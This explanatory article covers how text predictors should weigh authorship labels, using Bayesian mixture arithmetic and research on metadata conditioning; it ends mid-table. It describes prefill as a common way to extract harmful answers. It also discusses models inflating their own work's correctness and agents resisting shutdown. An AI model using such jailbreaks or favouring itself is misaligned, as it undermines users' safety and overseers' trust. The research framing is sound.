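# When a text predictor should take account of who wrote a passage

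## What an authorship label is to a text predictor

A text predictor is a system that assigns probabilities to the ways a passage may continue. The best-known examples are large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to predict text from a vast body of writing. The text given to a predictor often includes an authorship label, which is a statement of who wrote it, such as a byline, a web address, a speaker's name before a line of dialogue, or an instruction that begins "Here is something you wrote earlier". Different people write differently, and AI systems write differently from people, so a label is often good evidence about what comes next. It is less clear how much weight a predictor should give the label, especially when it names the predictor as the author.

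Suppose a text predictor is given the unfinished sentence "I have been over the measurements for the bridge twice, and they are". Above it is one of three labels: "Written by Isambard Kingdom Brunel" (the Victorian engineer), "Written by an AI", or "Written by you", where "you" is the predictor. Which changes in the prediction would each label justify?

Brunel's name should make the vocabulary of a nineteenth-century engineer more probable, and a continuation about software should lose nearly all its probability. "An AI" should also change the prediction somewhat, though it is vaguer, since it covers many systems with different habits as well as every talking computer in fiction. The right response to "you" is harder to determine. If the predictor did write the sentence, the label narrows the author down to a single system, and a change in the prediction may be proper. But the author of the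 sentence is also vouching for a piece of work, and under this label the work is the predictor's own. A system with a stake in how its work looks might give "correct" a higher probability for that reason, which is not evidence that the work is correct.

### Probabilities, surprise and entropy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) define the model as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, which gives the probability of each possible next token based on the tokens so far. To write, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats.

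Scoring uses the same distribution without drawing anything. Someone supplies a finished passage, and the software reads off the probability that the model gave to each token when its turn came. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole passage. It is easier to add their logarithms:

$$\ln P(x_1 \ldots x_n \mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i \mid c, x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, including any label, and $x_1 \ldots x_n$ is the passage. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, measured in nats, and surprise is the negative of the log-probability. A token with probability 1 has a surprise of 0 nats, a token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and a token with probability 1/100 has a surprise of 4.61 nats.

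Suppose the bridge sentence ends "correct to the inch". With invented numbers, and treating each word as one token, the scores might be:

| Token | Probability, no label | Log-probability | Probability, label "Brunel" | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| to | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| the | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| inch | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
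| whole ending | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.04 | −3.22 |

(The totals come from the unrounded figures.) The label raises the log-probability of the ending by 1.39 nats, which makes the ending four times as probable. But it makes "correct" less probable, perhaps because Brunel would have been more likely to write "sound". The token-by-token scores are worth keeping because a total can hide such opposing changes.

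The comparison works only because the words stay the same. A long passage has more total surprise than a short one, and a rare word is improbable under almost any label, so the difference between two scores of the same words is far more informative than either score alone.

Entropy is the average surprise expected at the next token, calculated before that token is known. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, write it as $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. If the candidates after "they are" were "correct" at 0.5 and "wrong" and "fine" at 0.25 each, the entropy would be 1.04 nats. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it would be 0.39. Low entropy means the prediction is confident, but a confident prediction can be inaccurate. If the next token were "wrong", its surprise would be 1.39 nats under the first prediction and 3.00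 under the second, more confident one.

Training a language model on existing text adjusts it to lower its average surprise, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. If a word follows a certain phrase exactly half the time, a model that gives it a probability of 0.5 averages 0.69 nats of surprise on whether the word appears, while a model that gives it 0.9 averages 1.20. Likewise, a model has higher average surprise if it ignores an informative byline or gives one too much weight. An ideal text predictor therefore assigns the true probabilities conditional on everything in its prompt, though real models only approximate this.

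### What a label adds to the words

Predicting text already involves guessing about its author. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia written by a committee with three equally common kinds of member. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is written by one member and left unsigned. The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but most of its articles are coherent, and a predictor can do well only by inferring from an article's opening statements which kind of member wrote it. If the articles had bylines, the predictor could have this information from the first word instead of inferring it over several statements. By the end of a long article the byline would add little, because the predictor could already infer the kind of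 member from the text.

A byline can also be false. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares training a language model to training a system to predict what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world become text on the internet and then training data. A prompt conditions the model on an observation made through that camera, never directly on a fact about the world. The words "New York Times" at the top of an article are weaker evidence of who published it than the newspaper's own web address would be, but even an address in the training data is an observation, and someone may have faked it or attached it to the wrong page.

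The line "Written by Isambard Kingdom Brunel" should shift a predictor's output towards texts that carry such a line. These include his letters, but also pastiches, school exercises and the prompts of people testing language models, so the shift should usually be smaller than if the authorship were certain. "Written by you" is an odder label, because "you" in most of what people have written is a human reader, and training only on that text would not particularly lead a model to connect the word with itself.

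### Chat models and whose turn it is

That connection, where it exists, probably comes from how developers turn a predictor into an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe two phases in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pre-training, the model learns to predict documents of every sort, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers give it dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust the model to make helpful and accurate replies from the Assistant more likely and harmful ones less likely. The result is a post-trained model.

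A chat is still a single text for the model to continue. The software formats the conversation as a transcript and opens each turn with a marker that names the speaker, so every chat contains authorship labels. Shanahan and colleagues compare the format to the script of a play, with cues that the software removes before the user sees the reply. For a post-trained model, the marker that opens the Assistant's turn comes about as close as any label does to meaning "you".

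The marker doesn't guarantee that the model wrote the words after it. The model usually generates them, but a developer or a user with the right access can write the start of the Assistant's turn and have the model continue from there, a technique called prefill. Marks and colleagues mention that people commonly use prefill to get answers to harmful requests by starting the reply with "Sure, I'm happy to help you", after which the most consistent continuation is to help.

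Text that the model itself generated in the present context is on-policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action. Here, the action is the next token. Text from any other source is off-policy, including the user's messages, a pasted web page, another model's reply and a prefill. A label can misidentify who wrote the text. A prefill appears under the Assistant's marker although the model did not write it, and anyone can copy one of the model's replies into a user's message, where it is labeled as the user's. To measure the label's effect, an experimenter needs to keep the words fixed and change only the label. Comparing a model's predictions on its own replies with its predictions on other people's prose changes the words as well as the author.

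### Evidential shifts and self-interested ones

The evidential shift is the change in a prediction justified by what a label reveals about the text. An ideal predictor changes its prediction by exactly this amount. If the invented figures for the bridge sentence were the true frequencies, the evidential shift for "correct to the inch" under Brunel's name would be a rise of 1.39 nats. The shift can also be a fall or zero, and it depends on what else is in the prompt. Bayes' rule gives the formula, which is simplest when there are only two possible authors.

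A self-interested framing effect is a change in a prediction that occurs when someone presents text as the predictor's own, exceeds the evidential shift, and serves some aim of the predictor. Suppose "correct" has a probability of 0.5 with no label, and the label "Written by you" is evidence that warrants raising it to 0.6, because this predictor's measurements tend to be right. The evidential shift is then 0.18 nats. If the predictor gives 0.9 instead, the total shift is 0.59 nats, and the extra 0.41 nats need another explanation.

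Self-interest is only one possible explanation. The predictor may give too much weight to bylines in general, in which case it should give too much weight to Brunel's name as well. Anyone arguing for self-interest has to name an aim and say in advance how it would bias the predictions. A system that gains from looking competent should lean towards "correct" when the work is its own but not when it is Brunel's. A system that aims to make prediction easy should lean towards whatever leads to dull and regular text, whether or not it is flattering.

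A predictor may also produce self-serving text because the author it is predicting has aims. Science fiction is full of AI systems that turn on people to protect themselves, and Shanahan and colleagues expect a dialogue system with a suitable prompt to play that part. If the label "an AI" makes self-serving sentences more probable, the predictor may only be predicting accurately how texts about AIs tend to go. In that case the self-interest belongs to the character, and the predictor is still using the label as evidence about the text. The same difficulty affects the markers of agency that Hubinger and colleagues propose looking for. One marker is whether a model overrates its own answer after being told that its own rating is the one that counts. They point out that a pure predictor would also score higher on such markers if its prompt led it to portray an agent.

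### Simulators and agents

People dispute whether a language model has aims of its own beyond those of its characters. On the simulator view, it has none. The best-known statement of this view is *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), which distinguishes the simulator, the trained rule for continuing text, from the simulacra, the characters that appear when the rule runs. The simulator relates to its characters as physical law relates to the things that move under it, and favours none of them. janus argues that a model that wanted to predict well would steer towards text that is easier to predict, try to improve itself, and resist being shut down. janus expects none of this from a model trained purely on prediction, because such training never samples the model's output or evaluates what the output leads to. The blog Astral Codex Ten contrasts GPT, which only ever continues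 the text, with a person who has the job of predicting a manuscript's text and might phone the library that holds it. Shanahan and colleagues add that the model never settles on one character. They compare it to a player of twenty questions who has no object in mind and gives answers that some object would fit. They deny that there is an agent behind the characters with "self-serving goals" of its own. If they are right, "you" refers to a character in the same way that "Brunel" does, and the prediction should change as much as the evidence warrants.

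On the agent view, training can produce a system that pursues outcomes. *Agents, Tools and Simulators*, a 2025 essay, illustrates the difference with chess: a network trained to imitate grandmasters will reproduce their likely mistakes, while a network trained by reinforcement learning to win will try to win from every position. The essay argues that language models with reinforcement learning in their post-training now behave more like the second network, as agents that use a simulator. Marks and colleagues describe the extreme form of the view, without taking a position on it, as a "masked shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons, much as an actor playing Hamlet could have him argue for higher actors' pay. Asvin G. and Lindsey propose a milder idea they call enaction. Post-training usually adjusts only the Assistant's words, and it may select them by how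 well they work, so a model might come to treat those words as actions that shape what it will read next. Such a model could benefit from recognising its own text and predicting it more confidently, since confident predictions make sampling less random. Its predictions would then change when a passage is labelled as written by "you", without any bias in favour of its own work.

The case for the simulator view is much stronger for base models than for post-trained ones. Shanahan and colleagues say they are writing about the base model, and janus's argument depends on training in which the model's outputs have no consequences. Reinforcement learning removes that premise because the model's replies are graded and the grades change the model. This is still far from showing that a post-trained model will skew its predictions in its own favour. No reward depends on the probabilities it assigns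 to words that someone else supplied, so a habit of self-promotion learned in conversation would have to carry over to a task in which it was never rewarded.

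## Two possible authors: how far a label should move a prediction

When there are only two possible authors, the evidential shift takes a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose that either an AI or a human wrote a passage, and that the prompt so far puts the probability of an AI at 0.2. The next word may or may not be "furthermore". An AI would write it at this point with probability 0.04 and a human with probability 0.01. (All of these numbers are invented.)

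"Furthermore" can come next in two ways. Either an AI is the author and writes it, which has probability 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008, or a human is the author and writes it, which has probability 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. The prediction without a label is the sum, 0.016. In general, if $c$ is the prompt and $w$ is the next word,

$$P(w \mid c) = P(\text{AI} \mid c)\,P(w \mid \text{AI}, c) + P(\text{human} \mid c)\,P(w \mid \text{human}, c)$$

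The prediction is a mixture, an average of the two authors' separate predictions weighted by the probability that each wrote the passage.

If a label names an AI and the predictor can trust it completely, the weight on the AI becomes 1 and the prediction rises to 0.04. That is 2.5 times the unlabelled prediction, a gain of 0.92 nats. A trusted label naming a human would lower the prediction to 0.01, a loss of 0.47 nats. The loss is smaller than the gain because the unlabelled prediction already gave more weight to the human.

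If every passage carried a truthful label, one in five would name an AI and four in five a human, and the average of the two labelled predictions, weighted by those shares, would again be 0.016. So labels should not, on average, make a given word more probable. If they did, the unlabelled prediction was too low. And if every label that could appear on a piece of work made "correct" more probable, authorship could not be the reason.

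### Authors as hidden variables

The author here is a hidden variable, which affects the text but has to be inferred by the predictor. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same kind of averaging to explain how language models pick up a task from examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns "Polish" the highest probability. In their account, every training document has a hidden concept that governs which words follow which. A predictor that fits such documents exactly must average over the possible concepts, weighting each by its probability given the prompt. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) applies the idea to authorship. It proposes that language models infer what kind of author is writing their training text,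 as a predictor has to do with Andreas's unsigned encyclopedia.

Training tends to move a model's predictions toward those of the mixture. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) show in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that if the data come from a mixture of sources, the mixture itself is the only predictor with the lowest possible expected surprise. A trained network reaches it if the network can represent it and training finds the right settings. They tested this with small networks, including transformers (the design behind current language models), on sequences of 0s and 1s whose underlying frequencies changed at unmarked points. The networks came close to exact Bayesian algorithms. Nobody can make that comparison for all human writing, because the exact answer is unknown.

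### Screening off

The weight on each author changes as the passage goes on. Suppose the predictor has now read an opening that was 50 times as likely to come from an AI as from a human. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 50. The odds of an AI were 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and they become 12.5, which is a probability of 0.926. If the chances of "furthermore" under each author are the same as before, the unlabelled prediction is now

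$$0.926 \times 0.04 + 0.074 \times 0.01 = 0.0378$$

A trusted AI label still makes it 0.04, but this is a gain of only 0.06 nats, where the same label was worth 0.92 nats at the start. The opening has nearly screened off the label: it already reveals almost everything that the label would add. (The calculation treats the opening as an observation of what some author wrote, which is the wrong treatment for words that the predictor has just generated itself.)

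A trusted label that contradicts the text by naming a human should still move the prediction a lot, from 0.0378 down to 0.01, a loss of 1.33 nats. The predictor should give such a label only about a 7% chance of appearing. Screening off is complete only when the text leaves no doubt about the author, or when the remaining doubt makes no difference to the next word.

Xie and colleagues prove a version of this for hidden concepts. As examples accumulate in the prompt, the weight on every wrong concept shrinks exponentially relative to the right one, provided the concepts differ enough to outweigh the noise from joining unrelated examples. They also trained small networks on 1,000 synthetic documents drawn from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It stayed flat, however, when all the training documents shared one concept, and the networks failed on concepts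 absent from training. Similarly, a predictor cannot use the text to identify a kind of author it has never learned to represent.

An older kind of model shows the same fading on real documents. *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) compares models that predict the rest of a scientific paper from some of its words. The model that was given the author predicted better when few words were visible. Its advantage faded as more words appeared, and eventually the assumption that the paper would resemble the author's earlier work made its predictions worse. An ideal predictor would not have that last problem on average, because it would account for how much authors vary from one paper to the next.

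### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Suppose the label is right 90% of the time, whoever wrote the passage. It names an AI on 90% of AI passages and on 10% of human ones. Going back to the start of the passage, where the probability of an AI was 0.2, an AI label now multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. They rise from 0.25 to 2.25, which is a probability of 0.692, and the prediction for "furthermore" becomes

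$$0.692 \times 0.04 + 0.308 \times 0.01 = 0.031$$

The gain is 0.65 nats, against 0.92 for a label that is never wrong.

"Right 90% of the time" could also mean that 90% of the passages labelled as AI are by AIs. The probability of an AI author is then 0.9, and the prediction becomes 0.037. The predictor doesn't need to adjust for AI passages being in the minority, because the 90% already reflects that. It needs to adjust only under the first reading, where the 90% describes how the labeller behaves.

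Suppose instead that someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. An AI label would then be equally common on AI and human passages, so it would multiply the odds by 1 and leave the prediction at 0.016. A label's effect on the prediction depends on how much more often it appears with one author than with the other. A label that is wrong 90% of the time is therefore as useful as one that is right 90% of the time, as long as the predictor reverses it.

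### The most a label can add, and the most it can cost

So far the label has affected a single word. Over a whole passage $x$, the mixture puts a limit on the total gain. The unlabelled probability of the passage is

$$P(x) = 0.2\,P(x \mid \text{AI}) + 0.8\,P(x \mid \text{human})$$

The second term can't be negative, so $P(x)$ is at least $0.2\,P(x \mid \text{AI})$. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

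$$\ln P(x \mid \text{AI}) - \ln P(x) \le -\ln 0.2 = 1.61$$

A trusted AI label can therefore raise the log-probability of the passage by at most 1.61 nats, however long the passage is. Genewein and colleagues state the general result that, for any number of possible sources, using the mixture instead of the best source lowers the passage's log-probability by at most the negative logarithm of that source's prior probability.

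It may seem odd that a longer passage doesn't give the label more to do. Suppose every word in the passage is like "furthermore", with probability 0.04 from an AI and 0.01 from a human. Each word then makes an AI author more likely, and the label has less to add to the next one:

| Words already read | Probability of an AI | Prediction for next word, no label | Gain from the label on next word (nats) | Total gain including next word (nats) |
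|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.0160 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.0250 | 0.47 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.0340 | 0.16 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.0382 | 0.05 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 0.0395 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.) Nearly all of the gain arrives in the first three words.

The cap is higher for authors who were less likely to begin with. For an author with a prior probability of one in a thousand, it is 6.91 nats. The cap is lower when earlier text already points to the labelled author. After the opening that was 50 times likelier from an AI, the label can add at most 0.08 nats to the log-probability of everything that follows. An unreliable label also has a lower cap. The AI label that is right 90% of the time raises the probability of an AI author from 0.2 to 0.692, so it can raise the log-probability of a passage by at most $\ln(0.692/0.2)$, or 1.24 nats.

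The damage from a false label has no such limit. Suppose an AI wrote ten of these words in a row, and the predictor treats a label naming a human as certain. The passage's log-probability is then 12.25 nats lower than with no label, and each further such word widens the gap by another 1.39 nats. A single word that the supposed author would never use has zero probability and therefore infinite surprise.

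A little doubt about the label fixes this. If the label is right 90% of the time and names a human, the probability of an AI falls from 0.2 to 0.027 rather than to zero, so the AI's predictions stay in the mixture with that weight. When an AI did write the passage, the false label now adds at most 2.00 nats to the total log loss compared with no label, however long the passage is. When a human wrote it, the doubt adds at most 0.03 nats compared with complete trust.

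Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, use a similar safeguard. They mix a small share of a uniform distribution into each prediction, so that no candidate has a probability of zero. A share of 1% adds at most 0.01 nats to the expected loss of a prediction. By contrast, in their test with four symbols, a predictor that used only the frequencies seen so far still gave some symbol a probability of zero in 75% of cases after 16 examples. Their safeguard limits the loss on each prediction, so the total can still grow with the length of the text, whereas keeping the true author in the mixture limits the total.

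### What a label is worth on average

The gain of 0.92 nats applies only if the next word turns out to be "furthermore", which is unlikely under either author. To find what a label is worth before the next word is known, one averages over all the possible words and authors. The result is the conditional mutual information between the author $A$ and the text $X$, given the prompt:

$$I(A; X \mid c) = H(X \mid c) - H(X \mid A, c) = H(A \mid c) - H(A \mid X, c)$$

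$H$ is the entropy, averaged over whatever comes after the bar if there is one. The first form measures how much learning the author reduces the expected surprise of the text. If the only question is whether the next word is "furthermore", a perfectly reliable label reduces expected surprise by 0.0036 nats, because the word usually doesn't appear and the label barely changes the probability that it won't.

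The second form is how much reading the text reduces uncertainty about the author, and it always equals the first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the same two expressions for choosing experiments, with a scientific hypothesis as the hidden variable instead of an author. The most informative experiment is the one whose results would, on average, most reduce uncertainty about the hypothesis.

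The second form also limits how much a label can improve the prediction of a whole passage on average, because reading cannot remove more uncertainty about the author than there was at the start. If the probability of an AI author is 0.2, the entropy of the author is 0.50 nats, so a perfect label adds at most 0.50 nats on average, however long the passage is. A label that is right 90% of the time adds at most 0.25 nats. These limits are well below the 1.61 nats that a label can add when it correctly names the less likely author, because most passages in the example are by humans, and for those the label only confirms the more likely author.

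### When a label should change nothing

A predictor should ignore a label if the visible text has already settled who the author is, or if the label only repeats a judgement about that text. Suppose a moderator reads the opening, thinks it sounds like an AI, and labels it accordingly. The moderator may be right 90% of the time, but if the predictor can judge the opening at least as well, multiplying the odds by 9 would count the same evidence twice. The calculation for the 90% label assumed that, for a given author, the labeller's errors were unrelated to the wording.

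Random assignment also makes a label uninformative, as with the coin toss, but only if the predictor has evidence that the label was assigned at random. Suppose a researcher puts "Written by an AI" and "Written by a human" on the same passage at random to test how a model responds. If the model is given only one prompt, such labels were usually accurate in its training text, and nothing in the prompt indicates an experiment, then the ideal prediction still moves. A shift in an experiment with random labels is therefore not in itself a mistake.

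Finally, the thing being predicted may not depend on the author. If the task is to give the value of 17 × 24, the answer is 408 whoever wrote the question, and the label is irrelevant. The label should count when the task is to predict the number that a particular author wrote down, because a schoolchild is more likely than a calculator to have written 398. A researcher who wants a case where the label should not change the prediction therefore has to make it unambiguous that the task is to give the correct value.

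### The presence of a label as evidence

The calculations so far have assumed that a label gives information only about the author. But, like Brunel's byline, the line "Written by an AI" also gives information about the kind of text it appears in. Such texts are unusual, since most passages don't include a statement of whether a human or an AI wrote them. If "furthermore" has a probability of only 0.02 in AI passages that carry the line, against 0.04 in AI passages generally, then the right prediction under the label is 0.02. The gain is then 0.22 nats instead of 0.92, even though the label is true.

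The label "Written by a human" is stranger still, because people writing letters or bridge reports seldom mention that they are human. It suggests that someone had a reason to raise the question, so it should make talk of AI more likely in the text that follows. Comparing a labelled prompt with an unlabelled one therefore mixes the effect of naming an author with the effect of having a label at all. Comparing two labels that differ only in the author they name removes part of the second effect, but not all of it if one label is more surprising than the other.

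This also raises the cap. If a label can carry other information, the most it can raise the log-probability of a passage is minus the logarithm of the label's overall probability. (The derivation is the same, with the label in place of the author.) In the original example every passage carried a truthful label, so the probability of an AI label was 0.2 and the cap was 1.61 nats. If one passage in ten thousand carries the exact line "Written by an AI", the cap is 9.21 nats. A gain of 5 nats from that line is more than authorship alone could justify at a prior of 0.2, but the line could still be legitimate evidence about the kind of document.

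### "Who wrote this?" and "What comes next?"

Bayes' rule ties a predictor's answers about the author to its predictions about the text. If it reads the word $w$, its odds on the author should change by exactly the ratio of the two labelled predictions:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid c, w)}{P(\text{human} \mid c, w)} - \ln\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid c)}{P(\text{human} \mid c)} = \ln\frac{P(w \mid \text{AI}, c)}{P(w \mid \text{human}, c)}$$

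In the example, the right-hand side is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A predictor that puts the probability of an AI author at 0.2 before "furthermore" must put it at 0.5 afterwards. If it still gives 0.2, either that probability or one of its labelled predictions is wrong.

The mixture formula gives a second check that doesn't require asking about the author. If the prediction is 0.016 with no label, 0.04 with an AI label and 0.01 with a human label, the implied probability that the author is an AI is (0.016 − 0.01)/(0.04 − 0.01) = 0.2. If the unlabelled prediction were 0.05, it would lie outside the range of the two labelled ones, and no belief about the author could produce all three predictions. Something other than authorship, such as the mere presence of a label, would have to be affecting them.

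The equation can also be used in reverse to identify authors. In *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024) gave a language model a sample of one candidate's writing, followed by a line saying that the next text was by the same author, and scored the disputed text by its log-probability. They did this for each candidate and chose the one with the highest score. In one example, a film review scored −958.41 after its real author's sample and −964.51 after another reviewer's. The difference of 6.10 nats corresponds to odds of about 450 to 1 if the two were equally likely beforehand. With ten candidates, the method was right 85% of the time, and it did better than asking language models to name the author. A model's predictions can therefore contain information about who wrote a text that is missing from its answers when it is asked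 directly. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that chat models' claims of authorship do follow some of their own predictive statistics.

Such scores identify an author only if the prompts differ in nothing else that helps to predict the text. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) tested a measure meant to estimate how much of a text a human contributed, based on how much more predictable the human's prompt makes it. They added meaningless codes such as "PX-7A9-A11" to articles, then scored each article with and without the codes in the prompt. On one model, the average score for identical articles rose from 0.17 to 0.68 when the prompt contained the codes, which were easy to copy but had no bearing on who wrote the article. Similarly, a writing sample that happened to mention the film under review would make the disputed text more probable for reasons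 unrelated to style.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested the consistency requirement on base models with up to about 15 billion parameters. In one item, about a speaker's favourite novelist, they measured how much a remark about preferring "social observers" shifted the odds between Shakespeare and Jane Austen, and compared this with how much likelier the remark was under one name than the other. Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the actual and required changes ranged from about 0.5 in the smallest models to 0.74 in the largest. But the changes were too small in every model. The best had a slope of 0.48, where Bayes' rule requires 1. At that rate, "furthermore" would raise the probability of an AI author from 0.2 to 0.33 instead of 0.5. The researchers suspect the shortfall is partly because the remarks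 they used were rare.

If models also under-use the text when they predict without a label, a label will give them more new information than it would give an ideal predictor, because they will have inferred less of what it indicates from the text. The label could then move their predictions by more than the cap, even if they have no bias towards a particular author.

A more basic objection to treating language models as Bayesian is that their predictions depend on the order of the examples in a prompt even when that order doesn't matter, whereas an exact Bayesian prediction wouldn't. Chlon and colleagues accept this and argue that the useful question is how much worse this makes the predictions. They had the model Qwen2.5-14B predict random sequences of 0s and 1s after 256 examples, with the 1% safeguard in place, and its expected surprise was only about 0.008 nats per symbol above the exact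 Bayesian figure. This shows that a model can come close to the ideal, but such sequences are much simpler than prose, so it doesn't show that the model does so for authorship.

Newer models compute probabilities much more accurately if they can reason in writing before they answer. Filbry and colleagues gave models all the probabilities needed to classify fictional proteins from experimental results. The models could not reliably compute even the simple cases without reasoning, but the recent ones were nearly exact when they could reason first. The researchers also asked for the probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers could all be true together. In almost every comparison, more than half of the sets of answers were inconsistent when the researchers asked in separate conversations. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure fell to 10% when they asked within one conversation.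 Scoring a passage under two labels uses separate prompts and leaves no room for reasoning, and models have been least consistent under those conditions.

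## Source labels placed before training documents

A language model has to learn from its training text how much a label helps it predict the words that follow. Developers can help by putting a label, such as a web address, at the start of each training document. The software feeds in both but computes the loss (the average prediction error that training tries to lower) on the document alone, so the model isn't trained to predict the label. If the label makes the document's words easier to predict, training adjusts the model to use it.

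The incentive to use a label is small for any one word. A perfectly reliable author label reduced the expected surprise about "furthermore" by only 0.0036 nats. But training covers billions of words, and many of them differ in frequency from source to source. Training should also lead the model to ignore random labels and discount unreliable ones, even though it isn't given their error rate.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) applies the mixture formula to a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, the model has to infer the source from the words so far, and a few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt could make it write like Reddit. With a label it can skip this inference, but a model trained only on labelled documents gets little practice at working out the source from the text.

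### From control codes to web addresses

The method goes back to *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text. Each training sequence began with a code for its source, so the model learned to predict text conditional on that code.

Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a satisfied customer's comment under the code "Reviews" and a scene with a screaming woman and a spider under "Horror". Some training documents came with their full web address, so the researchers could also test the model on invented addresses. They tried three CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister, identical except for the year. The model wrote about Bush for 2007, Obama for 2014 and Trump for 2018, so it had learned to treat part of an address as a date.

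Keskar and colleagues also used the model with Bayes' rule to rank sources by how likely a given sentence was to have come from each. They gave every source the same starting probability because they found that using each source's share of the training data favoured the large sources too heavily. Small changes to a sentence could change the ranking. For "Global warming is a lie.", the top source was a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum for simple explanations. They warn that the ranking does not measure whether a sentence is true, since contradictory claims often come from the same source.

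*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) used labels to make training more efficient. The researchers put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests with no labels in the prompts. Ordinary training gave 55.7 on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The researchers trained each model only once, so a difference of one point is somewhat uncertain. When they kept the labels until the end of training, the average without labels in the prompts fell to 50.3.

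The labels did not make the model better at predicting unlabelled text. Its average loss on held-out documents was about 2.59 nats per token, against 2.58 with ordinary training. Replacing each address with a random string gave the same test score of 56.7, so the meaning of the addresses didn't affect that result. It seems to be enough for the labels to show which documents belong together.

Adding a web address to the test prompts changed the model's answers. On questions about common knowledge, with no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with that of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The correct answers were the same in all three cases, but the model was trained to predict what a page at a given address contains, and a trivia site probably has more correct answers than 4chan. The effect of an address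 also depends on how the model was trained. In a separate test with an invented address for each task, the average score rose by 0.5 points for the model trained with labels and by only 0.1 for the ordinary one.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, compared several kinds of label. With full web addresses or detailed quality scores, a model needed 60 billion training tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without labels. Quality scores rounded to three levels did not help. This might seem to follow from the limits on what a label can add, since one with three values can reduce a document's total surprise by at most 1.10 nats on average. However, a label with 576 combinations of topic and format didn't help either, although its limit is 6.36 nats, while the detailed quality score had about 26 possible values and a limit of 3.26. So a label's usefulness in training is not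 simply a matter of how much it could tell an ideal predictor. (All the differences in average test score were about one point or less.)

Full addresses also lowered the loss faster than the other labels did. Fan and colleagues attribute this to copying, because the end of an address often contains words from the page's title. Such a label makes the text easier to predict partly because it contains some of the same words, regardless of who wrote them.

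At least one large released model was trained with labels of this kind. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the developers put a line with the content type, language, domain and source before each training document. They included the label in the loss at first and excluded it from the loss later, assuming the model had learned to use it by then.

### Artificial grammars with known sources

In real text nobody knows the ideal prediction, so it is hard to tell whether a model relies on a label too much. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, avoided this problem by generating their own text from artificial grammars. Each sentence starts as a single symbol and grows in five steps, each of which replaces every symbol with two or three new ones. Each step has two possible sets of replacement rules, and a fair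 random choice decides which set applies to the sentence, so there are 32 possible grammars.

The labels record these choices. The researchers trained separate models with labels of depth 0, 1, 3 or 5. A label of depth 3 gives the first three choices, and depth 0 gives none. For the models with labels, they replaced the labels with blank tokens in a random half of the training sequences. They computed the loss only on the sentence and its end marker. Since the 32 grammars are equally likely, a full label can reduce an ideal predictor's total surprise over a sentence by at most 3.47 nats on average.

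Training with labels clearly lowered the loss on test sentences that had labels, but made almost no difference on those that didn't. Ten tokens into an unlabelled sentence, for instance, the average loss was 0.7244 for the model trained without labels and 0.7248 for the one trained with full labels.

A difference did appear when the models had to finish a sentence from its first few tokens, without a label. The researchers checked by algorithm whether each completed sentence obeyed the rules, accepting either set of rules at each step. The table gives the share that did:

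| Depth of labels in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no labels) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
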